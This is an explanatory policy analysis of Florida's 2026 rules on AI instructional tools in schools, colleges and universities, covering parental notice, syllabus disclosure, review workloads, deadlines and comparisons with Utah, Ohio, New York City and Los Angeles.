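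Suppose a college has 4,000 minors who each take two courses, and half of its courses use an AI instructional tool. The college would send about 4,000 notices a term if it sent a separate one for each course. If students chose courses without regard to AI use, about 3,000 families would have at least one course with AI, so combining each family's notices would reduce the total by a quarter. The registration system could produce the combined notices automatically if instructors recorded their tools before enrollment opened.

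The duty to give notice applies only to tools that the college or an approved contractor makes available. So the college might not have to give notice when an instructor tells students to open free chatbot accounts, even though their data has less protection without a college contract. Trustees could require notice for any AI that students must use in a course.

The college rule gives parents no right to refuse the tool or get an alternative. Parents also have less access to records than they would at a high school, because FERPA gives a student who attends college control of that college's education records, even at 16. The college may share the records with parents who claim the student as a tax dependent, but it does not have to, so parents who learn that their child will use an AI tutor may never see the conversations.

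Two reasonable arguments support this weaker duty. A college class may have two 16-year-olds among 30 adults, and a parental veto could force the instructor to prepare a second version of an assignment. Dual enrollment students have also chosen college work, with its greater independence, although enrolling does not make a 16-year-old better at protecting personal data.

Parents get little besides the notice, so it should be useful. It could name the tool, explain what the student will do with it, describe what data the company keeps and give a contact for questions. It should arrive before the deadline to drop the course, because changing courses may be the family's only way to avoid the tool.

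### No deadline for the colleges

School districts must amend their policies by July 1, 2027. The text presented to the State Board sets no deadline for colleges, and it is unconfirmed whether members added one before voting.

The rule sets no deadline, so the duty to write a policy presumably begins when the rule takes effect, and trustees have a reasonable time to act. Nobody has defined how long that is, and the rule has no penalty for a late policy.

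Until a college's trustees adopt an AI policy, its students still follow the existing code of conduct. In spring 2027, the same AI-edited essay could therefore break a rule at one college but not at a neighboring one.

Colleges must also put the policies into handbooks, manuals and forms. If trustees voted by spring 2027, staff would have time to do that before the fall term.

### Companion AI is outside the definition, not banned

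The college rule excludes companion-style products from its definition of an AI instructional tool but does not forbid them. WUFT accurately described the text as a list of what instructional tools "do not include." Waagmeester reported that instructional tools "could not" simulate friendship or meet a student's social needs, which makes the exclusion sound like a ban.

The difference affects a college's duties. Suppose a college offers a tutor in the form of a cartoon character that coaxes students back every evening. A school district could not deploy that product. At a college, it falls outside the definition of an AI instructional tool, so the college does not have to notify the parents of minors or cover it in the policy on approved instructional tools. Both duties would apply to a plain tutor with no personality. A college therefore has fewer duties when a product is more like a companion,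 which is hard to defend as child protection.

The ban on unpermitted AI in graded work still applies to the cartoon tutor, because that clause covers "artificial intelligence" in general.

The July draft of the school rule had the same gap, and the department closed it before the vote. The reason it didn't do the same in the college version is unconfirmed. It may have wanted to let colleges offer adults a supportive chatbot, or it may have missed the problem. Trustees can close the gap in their own policies, which must address the "use and limitations of use" of AI in general. They could ban companion products, or allow them for adults and require notice to parents before a minor uses one.

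### Two colleges that already have policies

Some colleges already have AI rules they can build on. Seminole State College's AI procedure, which limits the use of evidence from AI detectors, is useful for the graded-work item on Florida's list, but trustees still have to check that its default matches the state's.

The *AI Syllabus Statements Implementation Guide* from Volunteer State Community College in Tennessee offers a model for disclosure. It requires students and faculty to disclose when and how they use AI in academic work, and instructors must put guidelines in their syllabi, using one of three options. The guide ties AI use to academic integrity, privacy and security standards, so it overlaps with Florida's items on legal compliance and graded work. But it concerns academic settings, so a Florida college that borrowed from it would need separate rules for business tools and campus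 visitors.

Neither policy was written to cover the six subjects on Florida's list, and the number of state colleges that already cover all six is unconfirmed. A college with an academic integrity policy should probably keep it and adopt a second policy for the remaining subjects, since the rule allows more than one.

### How the university regulation reached its second notice

The Board of Governors created a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in early 2026. Its chair, Ed Haddock, promised recommendations for the whole university system. In March, WLRN said a report on "near-term" AI use was under way.

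On March 25 the task force met in Pensacola to hear from a Google executive and three university provosts. According to the Florida Board of Governors' *Minutes* (2026), Haddock wanted a work plan for the rest of the year that would include feedback from students and faculty and lead to a published final report. The discussion covered jobs, research, cybersecurity and how to teach with AI. Board chair Alan Levine asked whether universities had guardrails for students' use of AI, and Google's Chris Hein replied that clear guardrails were essential. The minutes record no proposal about syllabi.

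The proposal appeared in June, before the task force had met again. *Public Notice of Intent to Amend Board of Governors' Regulations* (Sikes and Nelson, 2026), a set of slides dated June 24, lists "policy clarification & update" as the reason for amending Regulation 1.001. The full board's agenda for June 25 included a notice of intent to amend the regulation, the step that opens a proposal to public comment.

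| Date (2026) | Body | Step |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Task force | Panel discussion and plan for a final report |
| June 24-25 | Academic Affairs Committee and full board | First notice on the agenda, with three changes |
| September 2 | Task force | Staff scheduled to present the disclosure language |
| September 3 | Academic Affairs Committee and full board | Second notice on the agenda, with two changes |
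| Next board meeting after a 14-day comment period | Full board | Final vote possible; outcome unconfirmed |

The Florida Board of Governors' *Proposed AI Transparency Language* (2026) went to the task force on September 2, ten weeks after the first notice, although Waagmeester had written in August that the decision "starts with" the task force. The item was for information only, and the whole session was due to last 20 minutes. The order may not have mattered much, because nine of the task force's 11 members also sat on the 11-member Academic Affairs Committee. They included Commissioner Mack, the faculty representative Kimberly Dunn and the student representative Ian Seibert.

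The June notice, the Florida Board of Governors' *Public Notice of Intent to Amend Board of Governors' Regulation 1.001* (2026), covered restrictions on trustees after they leave office, institutional neutrality, and AI disclosure on syllabi. The September notice, which the Board issued under the same title, differs only in omitting the restrictions on former trustees.

That change is the best clue to why the board started again, since a revised proposal would give the public something new to comment on. Another possibility is that members never approved the June notice. The board gave no reason in its notices or agendas.

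The AI language was probably not the reason for the regulation's second notice, since second notices were fairly common that summer. The Florida Board of Governors listed 11 notices of intent to amend regulations on its June 25 agenda. According to the board's September 3 agenda, six of those regulations came back for final approval and five, including the one with the AI language, came back as new notices. The other four concerned nursing education, tuition, auxiliary services and shorter bachelor's degrees.

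If the board approved the September notice, the public had 14 days to comment, and a final vote could follow at the next meeting "if no concerns are raised." Comments do not necessarily stop a regulation, however. On January 29, the board approved notice of a different amendment to Regulation 1.001, this one on H-1B work visas. By February, staff had reviewed the public comments, recommended no changes and sent the amendment for final approval, according to the Florida Board of Governors.

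The outcome of the September 3 vote is unconfirmed, as is any final vote on AI disclosure. University lawyers should treat the regulation as a proposal until they find a final approval in the board's minutes. The task force's final report is also unconfirmed, and the Florida Board of Governors page for the task force lists no session after September 2.

### Two disclosures and a neutrality policy

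The regulation would require each syllabus to disclose faculty use of AI and any AI use allowed for students, but the university or the instructor would decide both. A professor could ban AI completely or allow it for everything.

If a state college syllabus has no AI statement, students are not allowed to use AI on graded work. A university syllabus without a statement would violate the disclosure requirement, but it would be unclear whether students may use AI. University trustees should add a default for syllabi that lack a statement.

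"Permitted" use also leaves out courses that require AI, which students may care about. *From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) describes how a small private university developed a policy over five semesters that sorted assignments by whether AI use was prohibited, permitted or required. Florida universities could use the same categories. A student who does not want to give personal data to an AI company needs to know before enrolling whether a course requires AI, and a statement that the course "permits" it would not be enough.

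The proposal's AI language covers only disclosure, so it is narrower than some other systems' policies. The Florida Board of Governors' *State and University Policies on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes policies elsewhere that set common standards and address academic integrity, privacy, training and oversight.

The same amendment would require trustees to adopt policies on institutional neutrality, the principle that a university itself does not take sides on contentious political and social issues. Both requirements add to the trustees' duties, which Regulation 1.001 sets out, but they otherwise have little in common. Because they are combined, someone who supports AI disclosure but opposes the neutrality requirement has to comment on a single package, and a dispute over neutrality could delay the AI language.

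The neutrality half of the regulation would change little for some universities. The University of Florida's *Policy on Institutional Neutrality* went to a trustee committee in December 2025, and the University of West Florida has a policy from the same month. These universities would still have to check their wording against the final regulation.

Professors should be able to explain an AI policy without violating neutrality. A professor who tells students to write without AI because the course teaches writing is explaining a teaching decision, not stating the university's position on a political dispute. A professor who used the syllabus to denounce AI companies' politics might draw a complaint, but the university could still respond that an individual instructor does not speak for the institution.

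### One syllabus for January 2027

University syllabi are already public. The Board of Governors listed an amendment to Regulation 8.003, on textbooks and course materials, for approval on November 6, 2025. The UCF Faculty Senate (2025) told professors that the amendment would require universities to post most syllabi 45 days before the semester and keep them for five years. Florida Atlantic University's *Notice of Proposed Regulation Amendment* (2026) refers to current syllabi for "all courses and course sections," so professors should check their own university's rule before assuming a course is exempt.

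Consider a fictional Professor Hale, who teaches Florida politics at a state university in a semester that starts on Monday, January 11, 2027. Forty-five days earlier is Friday, November 27, 2026, the day after Thanksgiving, so the syllabus really has to be ready by Wednesday, November 25. If it included the proposed disclosures, it could read:

> **AI in this course**
>
> I use AI to draft practice quizzes and to caption recorded lectures, and I check both. I do not use it to grade your work or write comments on it. You may use AI to look for sources and to test yourself before exams, but not to write or rephrase anything you hand in. No assignment requires AI. I will announce any change to this policy in class and post a dated revision. New limits will not apply to work you have already started.

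The last paragraph goes beyond the proposal because Hale has to describe in November how the course will use AI in April, and AI products change in less than five months.

If the five years start when the statement is posted, it will stay on file until late November 2031. It may look dated by then, which is one reason to describe kinds of help rather than name products.

A final vote after November 27 would come too late for universities to include the disclosures when they first post spring syllabi. Trustees would also need time to write their policies. Fall 2027 is a more realistic start, and the syllabus posting date for a class that begins on August 23 would be July 9.

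### What counts as faculty use

The board's notices do not define "faculty use." Read literally, the phrase would include a professor's use of a chatbot to summarize articles for research unrelated to the course. A syllabus that listed every such use would be long, and students would probably stop reading it.

A better test is whether AI produces something that students receive, helps judge their work or processes their data. For Hale's course, the results would be:

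| Use | Disclose it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests grades or writes comments | Yes | It affects how Hale judges students |
| Hale runs essays through an AI detector | Yes | It can lead to an accusation and sends student work to a company |
| A chatbot answers questions on the course page | Yes | Students may mistake its answers for Hale's |
| AI drafts quizzes or slides | Yes, in general terms | Students study from the result |
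| AI summarizes articles for Hale's own research | No | It does not affect the course |
| A spelling checker corrects Hale's emails | No | Students gain nothing from knowing |

The term "faculty" may not include graduate assistants, though they often do much of the grading. Students have the same interest in knowing that AI helped mark an essay whether a professor or an assistant used it. University policies should cover everyone who teaches or grades in the course.

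In March, Hein told the task force that AI could save professors significant time on administrative and routine tasks. If universities follow this advice, disclosure will matter more, because many professors would most like to save time on grading and feedback, where students are also most likely to object to AI.

Suppose Hale's department buys an AI feedback tool in February, and Hale wants to use it on papers due in March. The syllabus Hale posted in November was accurate then but would no longer be. The board's notices contain no procedure for revising a posted syllabus, so the trustees' policy should supply one. Hale could post a dated revision, tell the class before collecting the papers and keep both versions in the archive.

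This is still unfair to any student who chose this section because Hale promised not to use AI for comments. By late February, it may be too late to drop the course without a penalty. Hale should either let students ask for comments written without AI or wait until the next semester to use the tool.

Changes to permitted student use are easier to handle. Hale can loosen the limits during the term if all students are told at the same time and still have a chance to benefit. If Hale tightens them, the change should apply only to later assignments. A student who followed the posted syllabus when using AI in February should not face a misconduct charge because the syllabus was revised in March.

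### Academic freedom, flexibility and students' interest in knowing

Professors had complained about public syllabi before anyone proposed that they cover AI. Times Higher Education's *Florida board says syllabuses must be made public for five years* (2025) reported that some thought the posting rule had less to do with transparency for students than with chilling academic freedom. Unions challenged a similar rule for colleges, but the challenge ended without a decision on the merits.

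AI disclosure could add to that worry. A professor who discloses using AI for feedback could face complaints from parents or politicians who have never attended the class, and one who bans AI could face complaints about failing to prepare students for work. Either might write a vague statement or choose a teaching method that is easier to defend in public. No one has yet measured how often the posting rule has changed what Florida professors teach.

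But the proposal does not dictate a teaching method, so it threatens academic freedom less than a statewide ban or a required amount of AI would. The academic freedom objection is weakest against disclosing how students may use AI. Students can be punished for breaking a professor's AI rules, so they have a right to know them, and they would look for them in the syllabus. Disclosing faculty use is more intrusive because it concerns how professors do their own work, but students have a strong interest in knowing whether software helped decide their grades.

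Current practice suggests that requiring professors to disclose their AI policies can still leave them plenty of flexibility. The University of North Florida has no campuswide AI policy. William Klostermeyer, a dean and member of the university's AI Council, told the student news outlet UNF Spinnaker that the council decided against a single standard and let instructors set their own rules (*UNF AI Council favors flexibility over campuswide policy*). Professors must state their AI policy for each class in Simple Syllabus, the university's online syllabus system.

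The University of North Florida therefore already does much of what the regulation would require for student use. If its form does not already cover faculty use, the university could add a field for it. Under this approach, a student taking five courses may have to remember five different policies. A shared set of categories, such as prohibited, permitted and required, would make the policies easier to compare while still letting professors choose among them.

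A single AI rule for all courses would be a poor fit at the University of Florida, for example. Joe Glover, its interim provost, told the task force in March that the university had been integrating AI across disciplines since 2020. Students in introductory business courses and agriculture programs learn to apply AI tools in their own fields. A ban would defeat the purpose of those courses, but an introductory writing course might have good reason to adopt one. When Levine asked how the board should respond to AI's effects on graduates' jobs, Glover advised it to turn to individual departments for expertise. It makes sense to rely on departments for syllabus policies too. Whether the University of Florida already requires an AI statement on every syllabus is unconfirmed.

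The University of Minnesota has adopted a similar compromise. Since July 2026, its instructors have had to include a clear statement on AI in their syllabi, but they can allow or prohibit it in each course, according to *Syllabus Requirements Policy changes* (2026). Florida's proposal would also require the statement to cover faculty use of AI, and its posting rule would make the statement public weeks before the class meets.

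Much of the remaining conflict is about making this information public. Students choosing courses need to know whether AI will grade them and whether they will have to use it, but they don't need a public archive of every prompt a professor tried. A university could require a short statement on the posted syllabus and put details, such as instructions for each assignment, on the course page that only enrolled students can see.

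## Putting the school rule into effect by July 2027

Under the Florida Department of Education text, school district and charter school boards must "adopt and implement" an AI amendment to their internet safety policies by July 1, 2027, about nine and a half months after the State Board's vote. The state colleges have no such deadline.

### Why the deadline moved from January to July

The department originally planned to give districts much less time. On July 29, The Capitolist reported that they would have to implement the changes by January. By August 28, Waagmeester was reporting the July date, so the department changed the deadline between those reports. During that month it was taking public comments and had scheduled a meeting on the draft for August 5. The reason for the change is unconfirmed, and the Florida State Board of Education cover sheet does not mention the deadline.

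The most likely explanation for the July 1 deadline is practical. A January 1 deadline would have left districts 107 days after the vote, including Thanksgiving and winter break. Parents would also have received permission forms halfway through the school year for software their children were already using, and children whose parents didn't return the form would have lost access between semesters. July 1 falls between school years, so districts can collect permissions when classes resume in August.

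The Florida Department of Education's 2023 version of the rule requires boards to review and approve their whole internet safety policy by September 1 each year, soon after the new July deadline. A board that votes on AI in June could approve the rest of the policy at the same meeting. After that, the AI provisions will come up for review every year.

### From the inventory to the board vote

Florida law treats school boards as agencies, so a board normally has to publish notice of a proposed policy at least 28 days before adopting it. A district that starts in January 2027 could use this calendar:

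| Date (2027) | Main task | Work that can run in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| January | List the AI tools that students already use | Name a review team; pause purchases of new AI tools |
| February to April | Review the tools | Draft the policy; negotiate contracts; find non-AI alternatives |
| May 18 | Publish notice of the proposed policy | Prepare training and notices to parents |
| June 15 | Board votes | Publish the list of approved tools |
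| June 29 | Spare date if the board postpones the vote | |
| July 1 | State deadline | |
| Early August | Train staff and collect permissions | Set up student accounts |
| September 1 | Annual deadline for the whole internet safety policy | |

The inventory has to come first. Purchasing records will miss free products, so staff should also check which sites students log in to with school accounts. The 2023 rule requires a process for staff to request access to sites blocked by the web filter, and those requests show which AI products teachers wanted. Teachers will answer a survey more honestly if the district promises not to punish anyone for naming an unapproved tool.

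The policy can be drafted before the reviews are finished, because it sets the procedure and leaves the products to a separate list. Notices to parents must wait for the reviews, since each one must name an approved tool and describe an alternative.

The rule has no exemption for software that schools already use. If a district hasn't finished reviewing a tool by July 1, the safest course is to turn off students' access until the review is done. Dropping tools that hardly anyone uses would save a lot of work. A district could approve no AI tools for students, though its board would still have to adopt the policy.

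A requirement to "implement" is harder to meet than one to "adopt." Read literally, "implement" would require everything to be running on July 1, when most students are on vacation. A reasonable approach is to have the policy, reviews and public list ready by then, and to finish training and permissions before students log in.

### What Florida districts have done so far

Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, told state senators about its work on AI in October 2025. The district formed an AI council in the summer and fall of 2024, according to the presentation in the Florida Senate's *Committee Meeting Expanded Agenda* (2025). It surveyed teachers, district staff and students in four grades, held a board workshop that winter and adopted a policy in June 2025. The process took most of a year, about as long as the state has given other districts, and Hillsborough had more staff for it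 than most districts have.

The Hillsborough district recommends Microsoft's Copilot as its general chatbot and has been piloting MagicSchool, a set of AI tools, with teachers. Between June 1 and mid-October 2025, MagicSchool's users there rose from 1,933 to 4,206, and the number of items they generated rose from 55,662 to 87,062. The average number of items per user fell from about 29 to 21, so the growth came from new users. These numbers are little help in estimating the district's workload under the school rule, because the rule covers only tools that students can use. The number of Hillsborough students who use AI tools is unconfirmed.

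Hillsborough also gives teachers a five-level scale for assignments. At the first level students may not use AI, at the second they may use it to plan and research, and at the fifth they use it creatively to solve a problem. A district could adopt a similar scale to meet the rule's requirement to address "permissible classroom usage."

Sarasota County's school board has already responded to the state's vote by adopting a policy over students' objections, Sheridan (2026) reported in November in *Sarasota students warn of harms of AI in schools*. Board members said the policy brought the district in line with the state rules and called the guidelines a work in progress. Sarasota had a head start because the district's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use* (2024) already dealt with parents' access to AI interactions and warned that AI platforms collect data from people who log in with personal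 accounts.

| District | Position before the September vote | What has changed, or still must |
|---|---|---|
| Hillsborough | Policy adopted June 2025 | Any amendment for parental opt-in is unconfirmed |
| Orange | Policy in place, with an informal opt-out | Needs opt-in for direct use |
| Brevard | Policy adopted before the 2026-27 school year | Must check it against the final rule |
| Sarasota | Policy adopted October 2024 | New policy adopted by November 18, 2026 |
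| Lake | Guidance for students and staff only | Was waiting for the state's rule |
| Pinellas | Staff handbook and student guidelines by October 2025 | Any new policy is unconfirmed |

The Brevard entry comes from WOGX's *Brevard School Board adopts AI policy ahead of new school year*. A spokesperson for Lake told WFTV that the district wanted to see the state's rules before writing its own. That now looks sensible, because Lake has to write its policy only once, while Orange and Brevard may have to revise theirs.

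Palm Beach County also has a policy. Officials began drafting it the year before the board adopted it and told the board that the existing code of conduct would cover misuse, according to Pineapple Report's *Palm Beach County schools adopt limits for artificial intelligence use*. That approach deals with students' behavior, but the school rule mostly concerns what the district itself must do.

Miami-Dade and Broward are the state's two largest districts. Their current AI policies, approved tools and the number of students using those tools are unconfirmed.

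### How many hours it takes to review 20 tools

No published estimate of the workload exists. The estimate below assumes that a district wants to approve 20 tools that students will use directly, eight of them for prekindergarten through grade 5. It also assumes that nobody has reviewed the tools before and that staff test each one themselves.

| Task | Hours per tool | Tools | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
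| Classify the product and check the companion ban | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Test accuracy | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Check standards, viewpoint neutrality and discrimination | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Check disability access | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Read the evidence on learning | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Review privacy terms and negotiate the contract | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| Choose an alternative and write the notice and list entry | 4 | 20 | 80 |
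| Additional review for young children | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| **Total** | | | **608** |

One person working 40 hours a week would need about 15 weeks, slightly more than is available between February and April. Two people could finish comfortably in that time. The work could easily take half or twice as many hours, depending mostly on how thoroughly staff test accuracy and how willing vendors are to change their contracts.

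The 608 hours are about the same whether a district has 200 schools or five, so they weigh far more on a small district. Suppose also that every teacher gets two hours of training:

| | Large district | Small district | Charter middle school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 12,000 | 150 | 30 |
| Tools | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Hours of review | 608 | 608 | 84 |
| Review time per teacher | 3 minutes | 4.1 hours | 2.8 hours |
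| Hours of training | 24,000 | 300 | 60 |

The large district would spend far more time on training than on reviewing tools. The small district would spend twice as long reviewing tools as training its teachers, and it may not have a privacy lawyer or anyone who has read a randomized trial. The charter school limits its total time by using only three tools.

Small districts are also starting further behind. WFTV cited a January 2026 study by Bellwether, an education nonprofit, which found that the share of schools and districts with AI policies had doubled to 40% by 2024. Rural districts and those receiving federal Title I money for low-income students were less likely to have one.

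Districts could save much of this time by sharing reviews. In the estimate above, 388 of the 608 hours go to work that doesn't depend on the district, such as testing accuracy and reading studies. If ten small districts wanted the same 20 tools and divided that work equally, each would spend about 259 hours instead of 608. Existing regional consortia, such as the Panhandle Area Educational Consortium and the Heartland Educational Consortium, could organize this. Companies that run many charter schools could do the same. Each board would still have to approve the tools itself, because the rule puts the duty on each district and charter board.

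### Who trains teachers and administrators

District policies must require training for teachers and administrators on AI's "risks, limitations, safety, and compliance" with the rule and other laws. The rule doesn't specify a number of hours, a test, a deadline or a provider, or whether every teacher must attend. A teacher whose students use no AI tool needs much less training than one who runs a class with an AI tutor, but both may have to decide whether a student's essay breaks the rules on AI. Districts could reasonably hold a short session for everyone and a longer one for teachers whose classes use an approved tool.

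The Legislature considered a bill, SB 1194, that would have had the state train teachers on AI, AI detection tools and responsible use. The bill died in its first committee on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026). Under the school rule, districts have to arrange the training themselves.

Hillsborough's experience shows how hard it is to reach every teacher. From June to mid-October 2025, 375 people attended its summer sessions and 562 took its one-hour courses. Even if nobody did both, that is a small fraction of the teachers in a district of its size. For summer 2026, the district planned four-day academies with the University of South Florida and Microsoft to train 800 to 1,000 teachers, who would then advise colleagues at their own schools. Assuming six-hour days, training 1,000 teachers would take 24,000 hours of their time, enough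 to give 12,000 teachers two hours each. The academies would produce experts, but shorter training better suits the rule's emphasis on safety and compliance.

Districts also can't assume that the content of their existing AI courses meets the rule. Hillsborough's list of 11 course topics, which dates from nearly a year before the State Board acted, included lesson planning, effective prompting and boosting productivity, but not privacy or legal compliance. The caution applies especially to courses from vendors, which have an obvious interest in teaching people to use their products.

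The University of Florida is a better source for the compliance part. Its College of Education offers short online credentials for teachers, starting with an introduction to AI in October 2025, and also lists a module on AI ethics and compliance. It is unconfirmed whether the university has updated that module for the new rule.

### The University of Florida's task force

The university also leads the Florida K-12 AI Task Force, which helps districts write policies and choose tools. Maya Israel, the professor who presented its work to the Senate, listed 17 of the 67 county districts as partners, including Miami-Dade, Broward, Hillsborough, Orange and Palm Beach. She also listed three regional consortia and two large charter school companies, Academica and Charter Schools USA. The task force publishes guidance on subjects such as data privacy, classroom use and evaluation, and was planning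 case studies, pages for families and a survey of the AI tools that districts use.

The survey could be the most useful item for a small district, because it would show which neighboring districts have already examined a product. Its results are unconfirmed. The task force cannot make rules or approve tools for a district.

Its partners also include Google and Microsoft, which sell AI to schools. There is a good case for including companies, because they know things about their products that districts need to learn. But a company's place on the task force is not evidence that its product is safe or effective.

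### The teachers' union's support and its warning

The Florida Education Association supported the school rule with conditions. Its president, Andrew Spar, wanted any policy to protect data, ensure that technology is safe and suits students' ages and needs, and keep educators from getting extra work "without additional support."

The rule provides no money, staff or planning time. Central offices will do some of the new work, but teachers will have to attend training, check who wrote an essay, and run lessons in which some students use AI and others don't. In the earlier example, 15 of 25 students had permission to use AI, and marking the other students' work by hand took 20 minutes. Doing that once a week for a 36-week school year would take a teacher 12 extra hours, six times as long as a two-hour training session.

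Districts can avoid much of this by choosing alternatives that are graded automatically, training teachers during paid hours and having office staff follow up on missing forms. The rule might also save teachers some work, because with a list of approved tools they no longer have to read privacy policies on their own. The union's warning is still justified, because the rule does not require districts to take these steps to reduce the work.

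*A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) reported that districts elsewhere were also asking for more resources to introduce AI safely while public concern about it was growing.

### What happens to a district that misses the date

The school rule names no penalty. The State Board would have to rely on section 1008.32 of the Florida Statutes, its general power to make school boards follow laws and rules. The process has several steps:

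1. The commissioner of education investigates an allegation and decides whether there is probable cause to believe that a district has broken a rule.
2. The State Board requires the district to document that it has complied.
3. If the district cannot, the State Board may order it to comply by a certain date.
4. If the district still does not comply, the State Board may withhold some state funds, bar the district from competitive grants, require regular progress reports or report the matter to the Legislature.

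A district that is a month late but has scheduled a vote would therefore probably receive a letter, not a fine. The state would respond more harshly to open defiance. In 2021 it withheld money equal to school board members' salaries from Alachua and Broward counties, which had required masks in school despite a state rule that let parents opt out.

The state might not notice a weak policy. Districts must report their AI tools to the department, but the rule does not require them to submit their policies. SB 1194 would have had the state review districts' compliance with AI policies. Without that review, enforcement will probably depend on complaints from parents, who are much more likely to notice a missing permission form than a poor accuracy test.

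The district that granted a charter school's contract is usually the first to check whether the school complies. It can end or refuse to renew the contract for a material violation of law, but it would be unlikely to close a school over a late AI policy.

### Utah and Ohio also require local policies

Utah's legislature set almost the same deadline as Florida, requiring every district and charter school to adopt policies on AI and classroom technology before July 1, 2027. A draft of the Utah State Board of Education's *Utah Instructional Technology and Artificial Intelligence Model Policy and Implementation Resource* includes a complete policy that a local board may adopt as written or amend. Unlike Florida, Utah applies the state's model policy to any board that doesn't adopt one.

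Utah's approach is better for small districts than Florida's. A Utah charter school with no lawyer could adopt the model policy in one meeting and spend its time on training and reviewing tools. The draft also includes a sample letter to parents, a form for reviewing products and a template for the public list of tools. In Florida, every board has to write or find its own version of each, and a board that misses the deadline has no AI policy at all.

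Under Utah's approach, a board can end up with a policy that nobody there has read. To limit that risk, local boards must train their staff, send their policies to the state and review them at least every two years.

Ohio set an earlier deadline, telling districts to adopt formal AI policies by July 2026, when most states had only issued guidance, the Miami Herald reported. Ohio should therefore be the first of the three to show whether mandatory policies change what happens in classrooms, but it is unconfirmed how many districts met the deadline or what effect the policies have had.

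### New York City and Los Angeles chose to stop

The two largest school districts in the country went further in September 2026. New York City banned generative AI tools for students through eighth grade and called for limits on screen time. Los Angeles imposed a moratorium for students in all grades.

| Place | What schools must do | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Adopt a policy with parental opt-in by July 1, 2027 | At least one district has adopted a policy since the vote |
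| Utah | Adopt a local policy before July 1, 2027, or receive the state's | Policies are not due yet |
| Ohio | Adopt a formal policy by July 2026 | Results unconfirmed |
| New York City | Keep students through grade 8 off generative AI | The affected tools were unclear days before classes began |
| Los Angeles | Keep students in all grades off generative AI | Some board members did not know about the change |

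A district that bans AI avoids most of the work in the calendar above, including the permission forms and the search for alternatives, but it still needs an inventory. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that shortly before students returned, the city still hadn't made clear which tools the ban covered. Under a ban, as under Florida's rule, someone has to decide whether a reading program with a new AI feature is covered.

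In Los Angeles, the problem was communication. Education Week (2026) reported that the board had not authorized the moratorium and that members Kelly Gonez and Nick Melvoin were surprised to learn of it, though neither objected. Gonez had thought the district was still following the previous year's policy, which let older students use AI after completing lessons on digital literacy and responsibility. Florida's rule requires training for teachers and administrators but no such lessons for students.

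School boards can also restrict AI suddenly. Frederick County's board voted 6-1 in October to restrict it in every grade, weeks after the district had introduced Google's Gemini, according to TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI* (2026). A Florida board could make the same choice, since the school rule doesn't require any district to offer AI. Districts should avoid multiyear contracts and negotiate the right to cancel if the board withdraws approval, so that a reversal costs less.

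These bans are only a few months old, and no results on learning are available yet. New York's ban could eventually provide some evidence, because students there move from a grade with the ban to one without it.
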